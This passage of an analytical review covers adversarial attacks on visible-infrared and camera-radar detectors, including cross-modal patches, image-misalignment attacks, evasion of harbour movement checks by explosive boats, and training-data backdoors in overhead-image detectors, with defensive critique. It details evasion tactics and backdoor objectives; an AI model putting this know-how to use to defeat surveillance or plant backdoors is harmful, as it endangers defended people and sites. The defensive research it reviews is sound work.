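Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Adversarial Patch for Cross-modal Attacks in the Physical World*, used a single patch against both visible and infrared detection by altering its outline, which both cameras record. Their program adjusts the outline step by step to lower detection scores in both bands rather than only one. They reported success rates of 73.33 per cent against YOLOv3 and 69.17 per cent against Faster R-CNN, another common detector, and also tested the patch physically at various distances and angles.

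*Two-stage optimized unified adversarial patch for attacking visible-infrared cross-modal detectors* (2023) reports another physical test, in which a patch had a success rate of 100 per cent against an infrared pedestrian detector and 87.5 per cent against a visible-light one. The patch was fully effective against the visible-light detector only within 15 degrees of a straight-on view, and a drone operator can easily choose a wider angle.

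*CDUPatch* (2025) uses colours that warm up by different amounts as they absorb light, so that the visible pattern also produces a temperature pattern. It too includes physical tests. However, the infrared pattern may change with sunlight, wind and the state of the vehicle, which all affect temperature.

In August 2026, Huang, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *MEC-Patch*, tried to avoid this problem by using emissivity, a measure of how readily a surface radiates heat. The physics begins with the Stefan-Boltzmann law:

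j = εσT⁴

Here j is the power radiated per unit area, ε is emissivity, σ is a constant and T is absolute temperature. Two surfaces at the same temperature look different in infrared if their emissivities differ. Warming both equally raises their output in the same proportion, so the pattern should remain. A program searches for patterns that lower detection in both bands across many simulated scenes.

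The team tested MEC-Patch on five detectors and three image datasets, two taken from drones and one of low-light street scenes. The patch could cover up to 30 per cent of the vehicle's bounding box. The table lists attack success rates on DroneVehicle, which contains 28,439 pairs of visible and infrared images taken from drones.

| Detector | Random patch | CDUPatch | MEC-Patch |
|---|---|---|---|
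| YOLOv3 | 11.2% | 70.4% | 72.5% |
| YOLOv5 | 8.8% | 66.7% | 77.7% |
| YOLOv8 | 2.4% | 57.5% | 81.7% |
| YOLOv11 | 1.9% | No result | 73.7% |
| Faster R-CNN | 8.3% | 63.2% | 64.1% |

Across all three collections, MEC-Patch succeeded in 64.1 to 86.1 per cent of cases. Random patches succeeded in 1.9 to 16.5 per cent, so covering part of the vehicle explains little of the effect. MEC-Patch's advantage over CDUPatch is large on YOLOv8 but negligible on Faster R-CNN. In further simulated scenes, including snow, desert and a city at night, MEC-Patch's success rate fell to between 53.5 and 59.0 per cent, compared with 15.2 to 21.4 per cent for the patch by Wei and colleagues.

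An attacker who does not know the detector would do worse. Patches computed using one detector succeeded against the others in 36.3 to 62.7 per cent of cases. Against YOLOv11, the newest of the five detectors, they succeeded in at most 40.6 per cent.

All these results are simulated, and the simulation simplifies the physics in the attacker's favour. A surface that radiates heat poorly reflects more heat from its surroundings, which reduces the contrast. For two opaque surfaces in uniform surroundings at temperature Tₛ, the difference in what the camera receives is roughly:

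(ε₁ − ε₂) × σ × (T⁴ − Tₛ⁴)

If the vehicle is at 27°C and its surroundings are at 17°C, the contrast is only about 13 per cent of what the simpler formula predicts. If both are at the same temperature, the pattern disappears. Huang and colleagues mention reflection but assume that the vehicle's own radiation dominates. Only a physical test could show how often this assumption holds.

The paper also does not describe how the detectors combine the two bands, so the patch is hard to judge as an attack on fusion. In a separate comparison, the patch succeeded against YOLOv5 in 64.2 per cent of cases in visible light and 76.8 per cent in infrared. If a system accepted a detection from either band, the patch could succeed at most 64.2 per cent of the time.

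### When the two images do not line up

Early fusion assumes that a truck occupies the same place in the visible and infrared images. *Stealthy in Semantics, Antagonistic in Space* (Zhu, Ming and colleagues, 2026) describes CamoShift, an attack on this assumption. CamoShift adds a patch that looks like rust, dried mud or another natural texture, along with an estimate of how the patch would look in infrared. It then moves the truck slightly in the infrared image only, so the truck's heat does not line up with its visible outline in the fused model's input.

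For small objects, the shift can be up to 12 pixels in each direction. If a truck fills a box of 20 by 20 pixels and moves 12 pixels sideways, the old and new boxes share 8 × 20 = 160 pixels and cover 640 in total, so their overlap (intersection over union) is 0.25. A late-fusion system with an overlap threshold of 0.5 would record two objects, each detected by one sensor. If it required both sensors to agree, it would report neither.

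Zhu and colleagues tested the attack in September 2026 on four datasets of paired visible and infrared images and three detectors: YOLOv8, C2Former and COMO. C2Former and COMO have components designed to relate the two images in each pair. An attack counted as successful only if the detector missed the object at both its original and shifted positions. The table gives the success rates on COMO, the detector the team used to compute the patches.

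| Collection | Random patch | CDUPatch | CamoShift |
|---|---|---|---|
| DroneVehicle | 3.3% | 54.5% | 64.2% |
| M3FD | 2.9% | 44.4% | 65.8% |
| LLVIP | 7.2% | 24.3% | 57.3% |
| VEDAI | 9.4% | 49.8% | 62.5% |

The attack's success rate ranged from 57.3 to 87.0 per cent across all the detectors. On DroneVehicle, COMO's mAP fell from 88.1 to 21.8 per cent. The patches calculated on COMO had higher success rates against the other two detectors on that dataset, at 78.4 and 87.0 per cent, so the attack does not depend heavily on knowing the target model.

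The comparison with CDUPatch is uneven because only CamoShift could move the target. When the team built up the attack in stages, adding the shift raised success on COMO from 44.2 to 60.2 per cent. None of the stages used the shift alone, so the test does not show how much damage misalignment does without a patch.

The tests were entirely digital. The software moves the truck by cutting it out of the infrared image, filling the gap with invented background and pasting the truck back elsewhere. An attacker with that much access to the infrared video could leave the truck out. Zhu and colleagues present the shift as a model of the natural mismatch between cameras that do not record at exactly the same moment. At 0.3 metres per pixel, a truck travelling at 50 kilometres an hour takes about 0.26 seconds to move 12 pixels. A poorly synchronised system might have such a delay, but a patch cannot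 cause it, and a parked truck would show no mismatch.

CamoShift is better evidence of a weakness in fused detectors than of a practical way to hide vehicles. Engineers can reduce that weakness by synchronising the cameras.

### The record on self-driving cars

Researchers have studied attacks on fusion mostly in self-driving cars, and even there they have published few studies. Khan and colleagues reviewed 48 studies published between 2019 and 2025 and found only seven that attacked fusion. Three of these interfered with a single sensor, which was the camera in one study, lidar in another and satellite positioning in the third. The other four interfered with two or more. Only 15 of the 48 studies included real-world tests. Sixteen proposed some form of fusion as a defence, often without testing it against the attack they had demonstrated. The review excluded drones, whose sensors and surroundings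 differ from those of cars.

The strongest physical results contradict RAND's 2022 statement that adversarial attacks are limited to one type of sensor. The 2026 survey *Safety in Embodied AI* describes 3D-printed objects that every camera-lidar detector in the test failed to detect. Khan and colleagues describe a 2024 study in which objects interfered with camera, lidar and radar together. An attacker still has to place a suitable object close to the sensors, which is easier on a road than beneath a surveillance aircraft.

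Data from two sensors can also match when both are false. In *Cross-Modal Phantom*, Khan and Hasan (2026) inserted matching fake cars and pedestrians into the camera and lidar data of 400 driving scenes. They report that the detector accepted 342 of these objects, or 85.5 per cent. They built no attack hardware and assumed that an attacker could produce both false readings in the right place at the right time.

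Even as a simulation, this is a weak test of fusion. The detector's main component, PointPillars, normally uses only lidar, according to the team's own review. The false objects imitated real ones, so the result may show little more than that a lidar detector recognises convincing lidar data. Testing the false lidar data with an unaltered camera image would show whether altering the image to match had any effect.

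### Sensors that fail together without an attacker

The voting calculation assumed that the sensors fail independently. Zhang and colleagues question that assumption, citing an accident in Tempe, Arizona. On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a pedestrian who was crossing the road with a bicycle. The car had a camera, radar and lidar, and nobody was interfering with them.

According to RAND's reading of the official investigation, the software changed its classification of the pedestrian at least six times in the last 5.6 seconds before impact, and each time it discarded the record of her earlier movement. It also treated any object classified as "other" as stationary. The camera did not detect her until two seconds before impact. By the time the software identified her correctly, it had too little history to predict that she would cross the car's path.

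Zhang and colleagues count two of the three sensor systems as having failed, which would also have defeated a majority vote. Their reasoning is that an object unfamiliar to one recognition model may be unfamiliar to the others. Suppose half of each sensor's 10 per cent miss rate comes from cases that defeat all three. In the remaining 95 per cent of cases, each sensor misses about 5.3 per cent of the time, and the vote fails at a rate of:

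0.05 + 0.95 × (3 × 0.053² × 0.947 + 0.053³) ≈ 0.058

The miss rate rises from 2.8 to 5.8 per cent, and most of the misses come from failures the sensors share. Adding a fourth sensor that fails under the same conditions would not prevent these misses.

RAND infers that the car's software did not fuse its sensors and relied on whichever one reported an object, so the crash did not test voting. The clearest failure was that the software lost an object's movement history when the object's class changed. Uber later changed the software to keep that history, and RAND reports that investigators found the new version would have prevented the collision.

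### Which designs hold up better

Studies disagree about whether early or late fusion is safer. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Sensor Fusion Models* found early fusion typically better, but the advantage was substantial only when the attack altered the whole camera image. *Defending Multimodal Fusion Models against Single-Source Adversaries* (2022) found early fusion notably less robust in action recognition and in a test that combined video, sound and text. It attributes this to early fusion mixing altered data with clean data before the model has extracted features, whereas late fusion keeps most of the processing separate. That reasoning is plausible, but the action-recognition test treated several frames of one video as separate sources. Neither study settles the question for a drone with visible and infrared cameras.

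Adversarial training has better support. Against CamoShift on YOLOv8, it reduced the attack's success rate from 78.4 to 52.1 per cent, while cleaning the input reduced it only to 74.5 per cent and removing noise from the model's features only to 73.3 per cent. Zhu and colleagues did not report testing the most direct way to expose the shift, which is to use separate detectors and compare the object's position in the two images.

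Zhang and colleagues recommend combining detections over time with a system that keeps a record of each object and matches new detections to it, whatever class the latest sensor assigns. The change to Uber's software supports this for errors that don't involve an attacker. The record would also preserve a truck's last known position if one sensor lost it, but if a patch worked from the first frame, there would be no earlier position to preserve.

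Zhou and colleagues propose estimating each sensor's reliability, checking whether the readings agree, and switching to the remaining sensors when one becomes badly degraded. They based these ideas on their measurements but did not test them, although other researchers have tried a consistency check between a harbour camera and radar. Disagreement between sensors could also determine the order in which analysts review detections. In the earlier example, if one of the three sensors is suppressed, at least one of the others still detects the truck 99 per cent of the time. The system could send analysts the detections from at least two sensors first and keep single-sensor detections in a second queue instead of discarding them. The benefit depends on someone having time to check the second queue, and on the detectors not sharing training data that an attacker has poisoned.

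## A harbour camera checked against radar

A harbour camera stays in one place, and the defender can pair it with a radar that covers the same water. *When appearance and motion disagree* (Reifschneider, 2026) examines how the two could together pick out hostile uncrewed surface vessels, boats that are often loaded with explosives. Ukraine has used them against warships and ports around the Black Sea, and the Houthi movement in Yemen has used them against merchant ships. In July 2026 US forces sent three into the naval base at Bandar Abbas in Iran, according to The Maritime Executive's *U.S. Forces Use Unmanned Bomb Boat to Attack Iranian Shipyard* (2026). At 40 knots (74 kilometres an hour), such a boat covers five nautical miles in under eight minutes.

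In Reifschneider's chain, a detector classifies each boat on camera, for example as fishing or recreational. The radar measures each boat's position and movement, and software matches each radar track to a camera detection. The attacker can change the boat's appearance and choose its route but cannot falsify the radar measurement, so the attacker has to drive slowly to produce a slow track. Voting between the sensors would not settle whether a boat is hostile, because a radar track does not show the type of boat.

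### Patches on the hull

Reifschneider first tested whether a calculated pattern on the hull could fool the camera. The study used three detectors: a small and a large version of YOLO11, and RT-DETR, which has a different design. A program pasted a square patch, limited to printable colours, onto the lower hull in photographs of hostile boats. One version of the attack was meant to hide the boat, and the other was meant to make the detector report it as a fishing or recreational boat.

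| Attacker's knowledge | Detector attacked | Boats hidden |
|---|---|---|
| White-box: the full model | Small YOLO11 | 18% (6 of 33) |
| White-box: the full model | Large YOLO11 | 23% (8 of 35) |
| Grey-box: the same design in another size | Both YOLO11 versions | 18–29% |
| Black-box: only a different design | RT-DETR | 5–8% |

In 420 attempts across all these conditions, no patch changed a hostile label to a harmless one. When a patch removed the hostile label, the boat went undetected.

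The samples are too small to show that grey-box attacks work better than white-box ones. They are also too small to rule out some relabelling, because the 420 attempts reuse a few dozen photographs. If each photograph is counted only once, zero successes in 35 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 8 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. Reifschneider removed cases in which simulated glare, spray or blur alone hid the boat, but reports no comparison with a plain patch of the same size, so the patches may have hidden some boats simply by covering them.

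Relabelling has worked on other objects. Reifschneider cites a 2022 study by Shapira and colleagues in which a patch made a detector report cars as buses in more than 90 per cent of digital and physical trials. Boats may be harder to relabel because they look smaller on camera. The smallest boats in the harbour test were 32 pixels on their shorter side, so a typical patch on one would be about 11 pixels wide.

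The training data may also explain the result. Of the 25,262 images used to train and test the detectors, only 261 showed hostile boats, and few showed fishing boats. None of the shore photographs had a label for recreational speedboats. A detector trained on so few examples of a class may rarely report it, with or without a patch. The test was also entirely digital, so it gives no evidence about printed patches on a moving, wet hull.

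### Why hiding a boat can expose it

A boat that the camera misses still produces a radar track. A presence check raises an alarm when a radar track has no matching camera detection. A patch that hides the boat from the camera therefore triggers the alarm.

Walter, Barrett and Tam (2025), in *Preventing Adversarial AI Attacks Against Autonomous Situational Awareness*, tested a presence check against the opposite error, in which an attack makes nonexistent boats appear. They used recordings from an uncrewed research vessel off Plymouth. Their system compares the camera, the radar and the automatic identification system (AIS), a radio transponder that broadcasts a ship's name, type and position. It raises a contact's confidence score when the sources agree and lowers it when an expected match is missing.

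Patches that created false boats in the camera picture had an average confidence of 0.50 without the check, 0.43 after adversarial training and zero with the check. The check was much less effective when the attack reached more than one source. It lowered the score of a perturbation designed to create false radar and AIS contacts together from 0.69 to 0.54, while simple JPEG compression lowered it to 0.33. A single false AIS or radar signal scored zero, but three in the same scene averaged 0.69, probably because some of them appeared to confirm each other. Walter and colleagues write that the system performs better as the number of false signals grows, but this is true only between three and five signals.

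A harbour system also has to treat unmatched contacts differently. Lowering confidence in them works against false boats, but it would also lower confidence in a correct radar track of a boat hidden from the camera. Reifschneider's version raises an alarm instead.

The study does not measure how often harmless boats would set off that alarm. Even without an attack, the detectors missed 4 to 9 per cent of undisguised hostile boats in the shore photographs. If a camera failed to detect 5 per cent of harmless boats for long enough to trigger the presence check, the check would add 50 false alerts per 1,000 harmless approaches.

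### Disguise at sea

A disguised boat does not trigger the presence check. The camera gets only the label wrong and still detects the boat, so the radar track has a matching detection.

The Houthis have used this method. On 12 June 2024 a boat carrying explosives and two mannequins hit the bulk carrier *Tutor* in the Red Sea. The ship later sank. Covert Shores' *Houthi’s Blowfish* identifies the boat as a converted fishing skiff of a type common in the area, and suggests that navies may find purpose-built explosive boats too easy to recognise. Cardash's *Houthi USV WBIED attacks targeting merchant ships in the Red Sea, Yemen* says the mannequins are meant to make defenders hesitate to destroy the boat while it is still far away. It also describes an explosive boat that fishermen had towed ashore in Yemen, which lay among ordinary fishing boats for a month before villagers noticed wires coming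 out of the hull.

A disguise like this requires no knowledge of the detector and can mislead people as well as software. Unlike a printed pattern, it does not weaken with distance, because distance removes the fine detail that might give the boat away.

However, these cases are evidence about human observers. Reifschneider did not test a disguised boat on the camera and assumes that the detector would label it harmless. This assumption is reasonable for a converted fishing boat, since a detector that labelled it hostile would probably mislabel many real fishing boats too.

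### Two limits on movement

If the label is wrong, the boat's movement may still give it away. Reifschneider's first check flags a boat that moves too fast for its class. The second uses the closing rate, the speed at which the boat gets nearer to the ship or berth that the defender wants to protect:

closing rate = v × cos θ

Here v is the boat's speed and θ is the angle between its course and the direct line to the protected site. A boat moving at 20 knots has a closing rate of 20 knots if it heads straight in, and 10 knots if it travels 60 degrees off that line.

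Reifschneider set the limits using recorded harmless traffic, aiming for each check to flag about 5 per cent of it.

| Class reported by the camera | Speed limit | Closing-rate limit |
|---|---|---|
| Recreational | 21.9 knots | 10.9 knots |
| Sailing | 25.5 knots | 7.6 knots |
| Fishing | 25.5 knots | 14.1 knots |
| Passenger ferry | 29.8 knots | 28.0 knots |

Recreational boats often pass a berth at speed but seldom head straight towards it, so their closing-rate limit is about half their speed limit. Reifschneider had too few recordings of sailing boats to set a separate speed limit for them and used a shared one, which is why it looks oddly high. Both fishing limits are shared for the same reason.

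No public recordings of attacks by uncrewed boats exist, so Reifschneider simulated attacks using a week of AIS tracks recorded off the United States in June 2023. Each simulated attack begins with a harmless boat's real approach. At a chosen distance, a computed run at constant speed replaces the rest of the track and ends 0.3 nautical miles from the protected site. For boats labelled recreational, the table shows how often each check flagged direct runs that began within 4 nautical miles.

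| Speed of the run | Speed check | Closing-rate check |
|---|---|---|
| 10 knots | 11% | 27% |
| 15 knots | 12% | 94% |
| 20 knots | 12% | 95% |
| 30.3 knots | 96% | 99% |

The limits explain most of the large difference at 15 and 20 knots. A boat heading straight in at 15 knots exceeds the 10.9-knot limit but not the 21.9-knot one. Most of the speed check's 12 per cent are false alarms that the harmless boat's movement would have caused anyway, and the 27 per cent at 10 knots likewise comes from the recorded part of the track.

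The simulation is more informative about warning time. The closing-rate check flagged 97 to 100 per cent of runs that began 6 or 12 nautical miles out at 15 or 20 knots, leaving 15 to 21 minutes to respond. The checks flagged every run that began within 1 nautical mile at 30.3 knots, but left no usable warning.

AIS is an imperfect substitute for radar. Real radar tracks contain noise and breaks, and in a crowded harbour the software may match a track to the wrong boat. The study assumes every match is correct. But radar may update more often than AIS. When Reifschneider simulated typical AIS gaps, with a median of about three minutes, detection of runs beginning within 4 nautical miles fell by 3 to 5 percentage points.

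### Approaching slowly, or turning late

An attacker labelled recreational can avoid the closing-rate check by staying below 10.9 knots, but the approach then takes longer. From 6 nautical miles out, the time to the end of the run is at least:

(6 − 0.3) / 10.9 ≈ 0.52 hours, or about 31 minutes

The run covers only 5.7 nautical miles, so dividing the full 6 by 31 minutes would overstate the limit, at 11.6 knots. With the fishing limit of 14.1 knots, the minimum time falls to about 24 minutes, so a harbour with many fishing boats has good reason to collect enough local recordings to set a separate limit for them.

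If the boat stays below the limits of both checks, neither raises an alert, so these minutes help only if a patrol or an operator notices the boat for some other reason.

A boat that approaches at an angle can travel faster without raising its closing rate. At 20 knots and 60 degrees off the direct line, it closes at about 10 knots. The two checks together flagged only 1 of 30 runs on such a path from 12 nautical miles out, but each run took about 70 minutes. Going faster at a wider angle exposes the boat to the speed check. At 30 knots and 70 degrees, the closing rate is still only 10.3 knots, but the speed check flagged 104 of 105 runs that began within 4 nautical miles.

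The angled path becomes more dangerous if the boat turns straight towards the site at the last moment. In one set of simulations it turned at 1 nautical mile. The closing rate then doubled to 20 knots, and the check flagged 93 per cent of the runs, but the boat needed very little time to finish:

(1 − 0.3) / 20 × 60 ≈ 2.1 minutes

The check uses up much of that time because it looks at movement over the last five or ten minutes and responds only when the movement is above the limit for roughly a tenth of that period. The software also repeats the calculation only once a minute. The median warning was half a minute. The study does not count the last 0.3 nautical miles, which would take another 54 seconds to cover. Shortening the period would give an earlier alert, but brief bursts of speed by harmless boats would then cause more false alarms.

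### Alerts per 1,000 approaches

If either check alone can raise an alert, the system flags 4.9 per cent of all harmless approaches and 12.3 per cent of harmless approaches by recreational boats. The table converts the test results into alerts per 1,000 approaches.

| Harmless traffic | Flagged in the test | Alerts per 1,000 approaches |
|---|---|---|
| All classes | 37 of 757 | 49 |
| Recreational | 31 of 253 | 123 |
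| All other classes | 6 of 504 | 12 |

The overall figure depends on the mix of traffic. A third of the approaches in the test were recreational. At a harbour where 80 per cent are recreational, the same rates would give about 100 alerts per 1,000 approaches.

When attacks are rare, most alerts are false even if the detection rate is good. If there is one direct attack for every 1,000 harmless approaches, about one alert in 50 would be real, or one in 130 if all the traffic is recreational. That many false alerts may be acceptable if an operator only has to point a camera at the boat, but not if a patrol has to go out each time.

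Boats that come close cause more alerts. The closing-rate check alone flagged 31 per cent of the real approaches that Reifschneider used to build the attacks beginning within 4 nautical miles. The data also leave out small boats without a transponder, which the law does not require them to carry. The study does not show how often those boats would trigger the checks, although a harbour radar would track them too.

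Using the speed check alongside the closing-rate check added only five false alarms, and the speed check covers the fast, angled approaches that the closing-rate check misses.

### A camera that checks itself

The idea of comparing an object's class with its movement comes from PercepGuard, a defence for self-driving cars. In *That Person Moves Like A Car*, Man, Muller and colleagues trained a neural network to predict an object's class from the position and shape of its bounding box over several frames.

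PercepGuard detected more than 99 per cent of patches designed without taking it into account, and raised false alarms on 5 per cent of normal objects. Detection fell to 86 per cent against attackers who knew about the defence and used the largest patch, and to 42 per cent when the attacker could change more than half of the picture. The label and the box come from the same camera, so one patch can alter both. The umbrella attack by Xie and colleagues exploited this weakness with patterns that kept the box's movement plausible.

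Man and colleagues then gave the network the car's own speed and its speed relative to the object. Detection of attacks on the camera rose to 99 per cent, but this test used simulated driving and the earlier one used real video, so the added data may not explain the whole improvement. Comparisons within the simulation are more reliable. Detection there fell as the attacker gained control of more sensors, to 85 per cent when the attacker could also falsify the car's speed sensor and to 73 per cent when the attacker could falsify the lidar as well.

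In road tests with images and patches shown on a screen or by a projector, PercepGuard caught 43 of 45 attacks. It missed the other two when both cars were moving at 2 miles an hour, a plausible speed for the pedestrian the detector had reported. A disguised boat moving slowly towards a harbour avoids Reifschneider's checks in the same way, but the boat has to actually move slowly, whereas an attacker facing PercepGuard may only need to change the picture.

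### When radar is not independent

Reifschneider assumes that nobody can falsify the radar measurement, which is reasonable if the attacker controls only the boat, but does not hold if the attacker is inside the defender's network. *Attacking (and defending) the Maritime Radar System* (2022) describes tests in which false data sent through a ship's navigation network added targets to the radar display. The display's standard rules were supposed to prevent an intruder from deleting targets, but the researchers found a way around them on a commercial radar. If a harbour's radar and camera share a network, one break-in could affect both.

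An attacker with enough force can also destroy the radar. The Maritime Executive reports that US strikes had been destroying coastal radars in the area before the uncrewed boats hit Bandar Abbas. Without radar, the presence check and the two movement checks can't work as designed, so a boat that looks like a fishing skiff on camera can be judged only by its appearance.

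## Backdoors planted in overhead training images

A detector learns to recognize boats and vehicles by their appearance from training examples. An attacker who can alter some of those examples may be able to plant a backdoor, which changes the model's output only when a chosen trigger is in the picture. The trigger can be as plain as a black square. The attacker chooses this weakness in advance, whereas printed patches and digital perturbations exploit weaknesses that a finished model already has.

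### How a model learns a backdoor

The attacker adds the trigger to some of the training images. In most attacks on detectors, the attacker also changes the labels of those images, for example by relabeling a truck as a car or deleting its bounding box. A clean-label attack alters only the images, which suits an attacker who can supply footage but cannot influence the people who label it.

The defender then trains the model in the usual way. Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *DETOUR*, write the training objective as two sums, in outline:

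minimise Σ L(f(x), y) over clean images + Σ L(f(T(x)), η(y)) over poisoned images

As before, f is the model, L is the loss, x is a picture and y is its correct label. T adds the trigger to the picture, and η replaces the correct label with the one the attacker wants. In a clean-label attack, η leaves the label unchanged. Training lowers both sums together. Because the trigger appears only in the poisoned images, the model can learn to associate it strongly with the attacker's label, which lowers the second sum with little effect on the first.

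An ordinary accuracy test measures performance on clean images only. Even if the trigger does turn up in a few test images, the effect is tiny. Let p be the share of test images with the trigger, A the accuracy without it and B the accuracy with it:

measured accuracy = (1 − p) × A + p × B

Suppose a model is right on 90 per cent of ordinary images and always wrong when the trigger is present. If 5 of 10,000 test images contain the trigger, the measured accuracy is 89.96 per cent instead of 90, a difference too small for anyone to investigate.

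Inspecting the training images may not help either. Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, cite an experiment in which 48 professional annotators inspected images from 16 attacks. The annotators missed more than 86 per cent of the poisoned images in which the attacker had changed the picture slightly and left the label alone.

### Satellite images of three American cities

In *Quantifying the robustness of deep multispectral segmentation models against natural perturbations*, Bishoff, Godfrey and colleagues (2023) at the US Department of Energy's Pacific Northwest National Laboratory ran an early test on overhead images. They trained segmentation models to assign every pixel to a class such as building, foliage, water or road. The satellite images of Atlanta, Jacksonville and Omaha had a resolution of 0.3 to 0.7 metres per pixel and were cut into 27,021 tiles. One model received near-infrared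 images, another received colour images, and two more received both, combined by early or late fusion.

The team poisoned 10 per cent of the training tiles. In two versions of the attack, they drew a black line or a black square on each poisoned tile and relabelled its foliage as building. In the third version, "texture", they changed no labels. The table gives the share of targeted pixels that each model wrongly classified as building.

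| Input | Line | Square | Texture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-infrared | 92.1% | 92.8% | 88.9% |
| Colour | 92.4% | 93.1% | 90.5% |
| Both, early fusion | 93.2% | 93.2% | 90.1% |
| Both, late fusion | 93.7% | 92.8% | 91.1% |

Bishoff and colleagues conclude that the extra band improves accuracy but reduces resistance to attack. The evidence for reduced resistance is thin. The differences are at most about two percentage points, and the late-fusion model did no worse than the near-infrared one with the square trigger. The team repeated the training only for the clean colour model, so chance could explain the ranking of the poisoned models.

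The results show more clearly that the extra band gave no protection. The study did not test why, but the near-infrared model learned the backdoor without any colour images, so the trigger must have been visible in that band too. The second band therefore gave the fused models another copy of the trigger. Even a trigger visible only in colour might have worked, because a fused model learns from the labels how much to rely on each band. False labels could teach it to follow the colour band whenever the trigger appeared. A second sensor is more useful against a patch on a vehicle, where it can supply evidence that the attacker has not altered.

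On clean images, the colour model poisoned with the line had an overlap score of 0.841, compared with 0.761 for the unpoisoned model. A defender choosing by this score would have picked the poisoned model. But an eight-point gain from corrupting a tenth of the data is hard to believe, and the study does not explain it. Five clean training runs had a standard deviation of only 0.2 points, which is too small to account for the gap, so the two scores may not be comparable. The texture version's score of 0.767 on clean images is more plausible for a hidden backdoor.

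All the triggers were added digitally. The black square, 50 pixels wide, would measure 15 to 35 metres across on the ground. That is large, but the blurring that weakens a printed adversarial pattern at a distance would hardly affect a plain dark surface, which has no fine detail to lose.

### Correct labels on altered roofs

For the texture version, the team replaced the buildings in the poisoned tiles with a picture of foliage, which they cropped, resized, rotated and recoloured differently each time. Because these areas kept their "building" labels, the models learned to classify the foliage as building, even when the team later inserted it in other places.

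Bishoff and colleagues compare this to the roof gardens that many buildings now have. The comparison suggests that an attacker could poison a model by covering real roofs with vegetation, without access to anyone's computers. Labellers who knew from maps that buildings stood there would label them correctly.

Poisoning ten per cent of the 21,776 training tiles would take considerable work. That is almost 2,200 tiles, each covering a square about 300 metres wide at 0.3 metres per pixel. The attacker would need fewer roofs if satellites photographed the same district many times. The study tested only one poisoning rate, so it does not show whether a hundred tiles would have been enough.

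### Poisoning a detector of military vehicles

In *AutoDetect*, Liezenga, Wijnja and colleagues (2025) at TNO found a military detector much harder to poison. They built their own dataset because large public collections of military images do not exist. They gathered 1,456 pictures from public sources, showing 2,438 civilian cars, military trucks and tanks. Most pictures were taken from the ground, and the vehicles look larger than they would in operational footage.

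The team used a version of BadDet, a 2022 attack on detectors. They put a small colourful patch in the corner of some training images and relabelled every object in those images as a military truck. The attack succeeded if the trained detector reported other vehicles as military trucks when the patch was present. The F1 score in the table accounts for both missed and false detections on clean images. Without poisoning, it was about 94 to 95 per cent.

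| Detector | Images poisoned | Attack success | F1 on clean images |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv10 | 20% | 5–10% | 88–92% |
| YOLOv10 | 30% | 17–39% | 80–86% |
| YOLOv10 | 40% | 37–50% | 65–77% |
| YOLOv3 | 30% | 17–29% | 77–86% |
| YOLOv3 | 40% | 35–52% | 62–75% |

When the attack worked best, the detector had become so inaccurate that the defender would probably have noticed. Even the higher success rates may not reflect a working backdoor, because in many cases the detectors mistook vehicles for trucks at least as frequently without the patch. Liezenga and colleagues suspect that the false labels, rather than the patch, caused most of the errors. They still conclude that military detectors are vulnerable to the attack, but their results look more like ordinary damage from bad labels than a backdoor.

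### Finding the patch before training

The same team then built a program, also called AutoDetect, to find patched images before anyone trains on them. It uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses a picture and then rebuilds it. The autoencoder was trained on everyday photographs, so it rebuilds ordinary scenes well and unfamiliar patterns badly. The program calculates the average error in every 25-by-25-pixel area of a picture and flags the picture if the highest average is unusually high compared with errors on clean images.

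The team scored the program by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen poisoned image gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5. AutoDetect scored 0.941 on the military images. On COCO and VOC, two public collections of everyday photographs, it scored 0.965 and 0.970. An existing method for locating patches scored 0.902 on the military images but 0.633 on COCO. Several methods designed to find defects in factory products did no better than guessing on COCO.

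Half the images in these test sets were poisoned. On VOC, the program classified 95 per cent of images correctly. If it made errors at the same rate on a set of 10,000 images with 100 poisoned ones, it would catch 95 of them and also flag 495 clean images. Reviewers would then have to check 590 flagged images instead of all 10,000, and about one in six of the flagged images would be poisoned.

The program's main weakness is small patches. Its AUROC fell to 0.503 on COCO when the patch was 10 pixels wide. A 10-pixel patch also had the highest success rate at 30 per cent poisoning, 39.4 per cent, although Liezenga and colleagues doubt that patches this small can poison a model effectively. The program also needs some clean images from the defender's own field for comparison, but 99 were enough for the military set. The team did not test whether removing the flagged images produces a safe detector.

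### Why detector backdoors often fail

*BadDet+* (Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues, 2026) gives reasons to doubt the success rates in earlier work on detectors. A detector can draw more than one box on an object, but earlier studies counted a mislabelling attack as successful if the detector reported the attacker's class, without checking whether it also reported the correct one. When Dunnett and colleagues repeated BadDet on COCO with three detectors, the attack succeeded in more than 99 per cent of cases by that measure. But the detectors still reported the true class for 45 to 76 per cent of the objects, so an analyst would often have seen a correct box alongside the false one.

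Some studies measured how well a backdoor made objects disappear by the drop in the detector's mean average precision (mAP). But mAP also drops when the detector finds an object and draws duplicate boxes around it, so a lower score does not necessarily mean that any object has disappeared.

Many triggers also depended on a fixed size or position. In one test on traffic signs, an attack hid 59 per cent of the signs from a detector when the trigger's position was fixed and 28 per cent when it varied. In photographs of real signs with a physical trigger, the attack hid 15 per cent.

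Poisoning more of the data did not reliably fix these problems. Two of the four detectors kept reporting the true class alongside the false one even at a poisoning rate of 100 per cent. Raising the poisoning rate to hide more objects made the detectors noticeably worse on clean images.

BadDet+ gets around this by changing the training objective as well as the data:

minimise ordinary detection loss + λ × P

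P grows when the model assigns high confidence to the true class of an object that carries the trigger, and λ sets P's weight. The attack hid 97 to 98 per cent of objects on COCO and, with the trigger in fixed positions, 60 to 85 per cent of the real signs. But it requires control of the training process, which a company that supplies trained models would have and someone who can only get altered footage into an archive would not.

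The team's own results include exceptions to the finding that poisoned data alone is unreliable. Under an older attack that changed only the data, DINO, a detector with a newer type of network, learned to hide 98 per cent of COCO objects. Its mAP on clean images fell from 50.4 to 41.6 per cent, which a careful defender would notice. But a similar attack hid 94 per cent of traffic signs and lowered mAP by only three points. It also hid 70 per cent of the real signs. Poor attack results on older detectors are therefore weak evidence that an army's newer detector is safe.

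### A trigger that works anywhere in the picture

Liu and colleagues attacked DETR, another detector of the newer type, and tried to make the trigger practical for an attacker who cannot control where it appears on camera. They used an ordinary mug as the trigger, photographed it from several angles and pasted it into training images at different sizes and positions.

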